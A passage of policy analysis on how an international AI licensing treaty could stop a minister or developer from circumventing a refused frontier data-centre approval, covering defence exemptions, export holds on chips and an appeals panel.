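A government with a majority in parliament can repeal a condition in national law, so the treaty should oblige each party to keep the condition. If a state leaves the pool, the old rules should still apply to any application it has already received. Similarly, ICAO prefers regional bodies with formal legal agreements because they commit the members more firmly and make delegation easier.

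The minister might also try to call the data centre a defence project. Schwab and colleagues note that the EU AI Act excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and that similar exemptions recur in the other jurisdictions they studied. A licensing treaty could use the narrower exemption that Trager and colleagues propose, which covers only AI built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. A foreign company's commercial model would not qualify.

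The developer could also take the same plan to another country. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that international monitoring may be needed where states have an incentive to undercut each other's rules. To prevent this, the treaty would need to make the refusal apply in every member state until the developer had corrected the fault. Chip-exporting states could also wait for the pool's approval before letting the chips leave. That would stop the project even if the minister ignored the law, unless the data centre already had its chips.

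The testers could be wrong, so the developer needs a way to appeal. IAEA reviewers found that the Emirates lacked one. A second panel, with experts from states outside the pool, could re-examine the evidence while the project waited. If the developer showed that it could contain the larger model, the country would get its investment a few months late. If it could not show this, a minister who still wanted the project would have to ask parliament publicly to break the treaty, before the chips had arrived.
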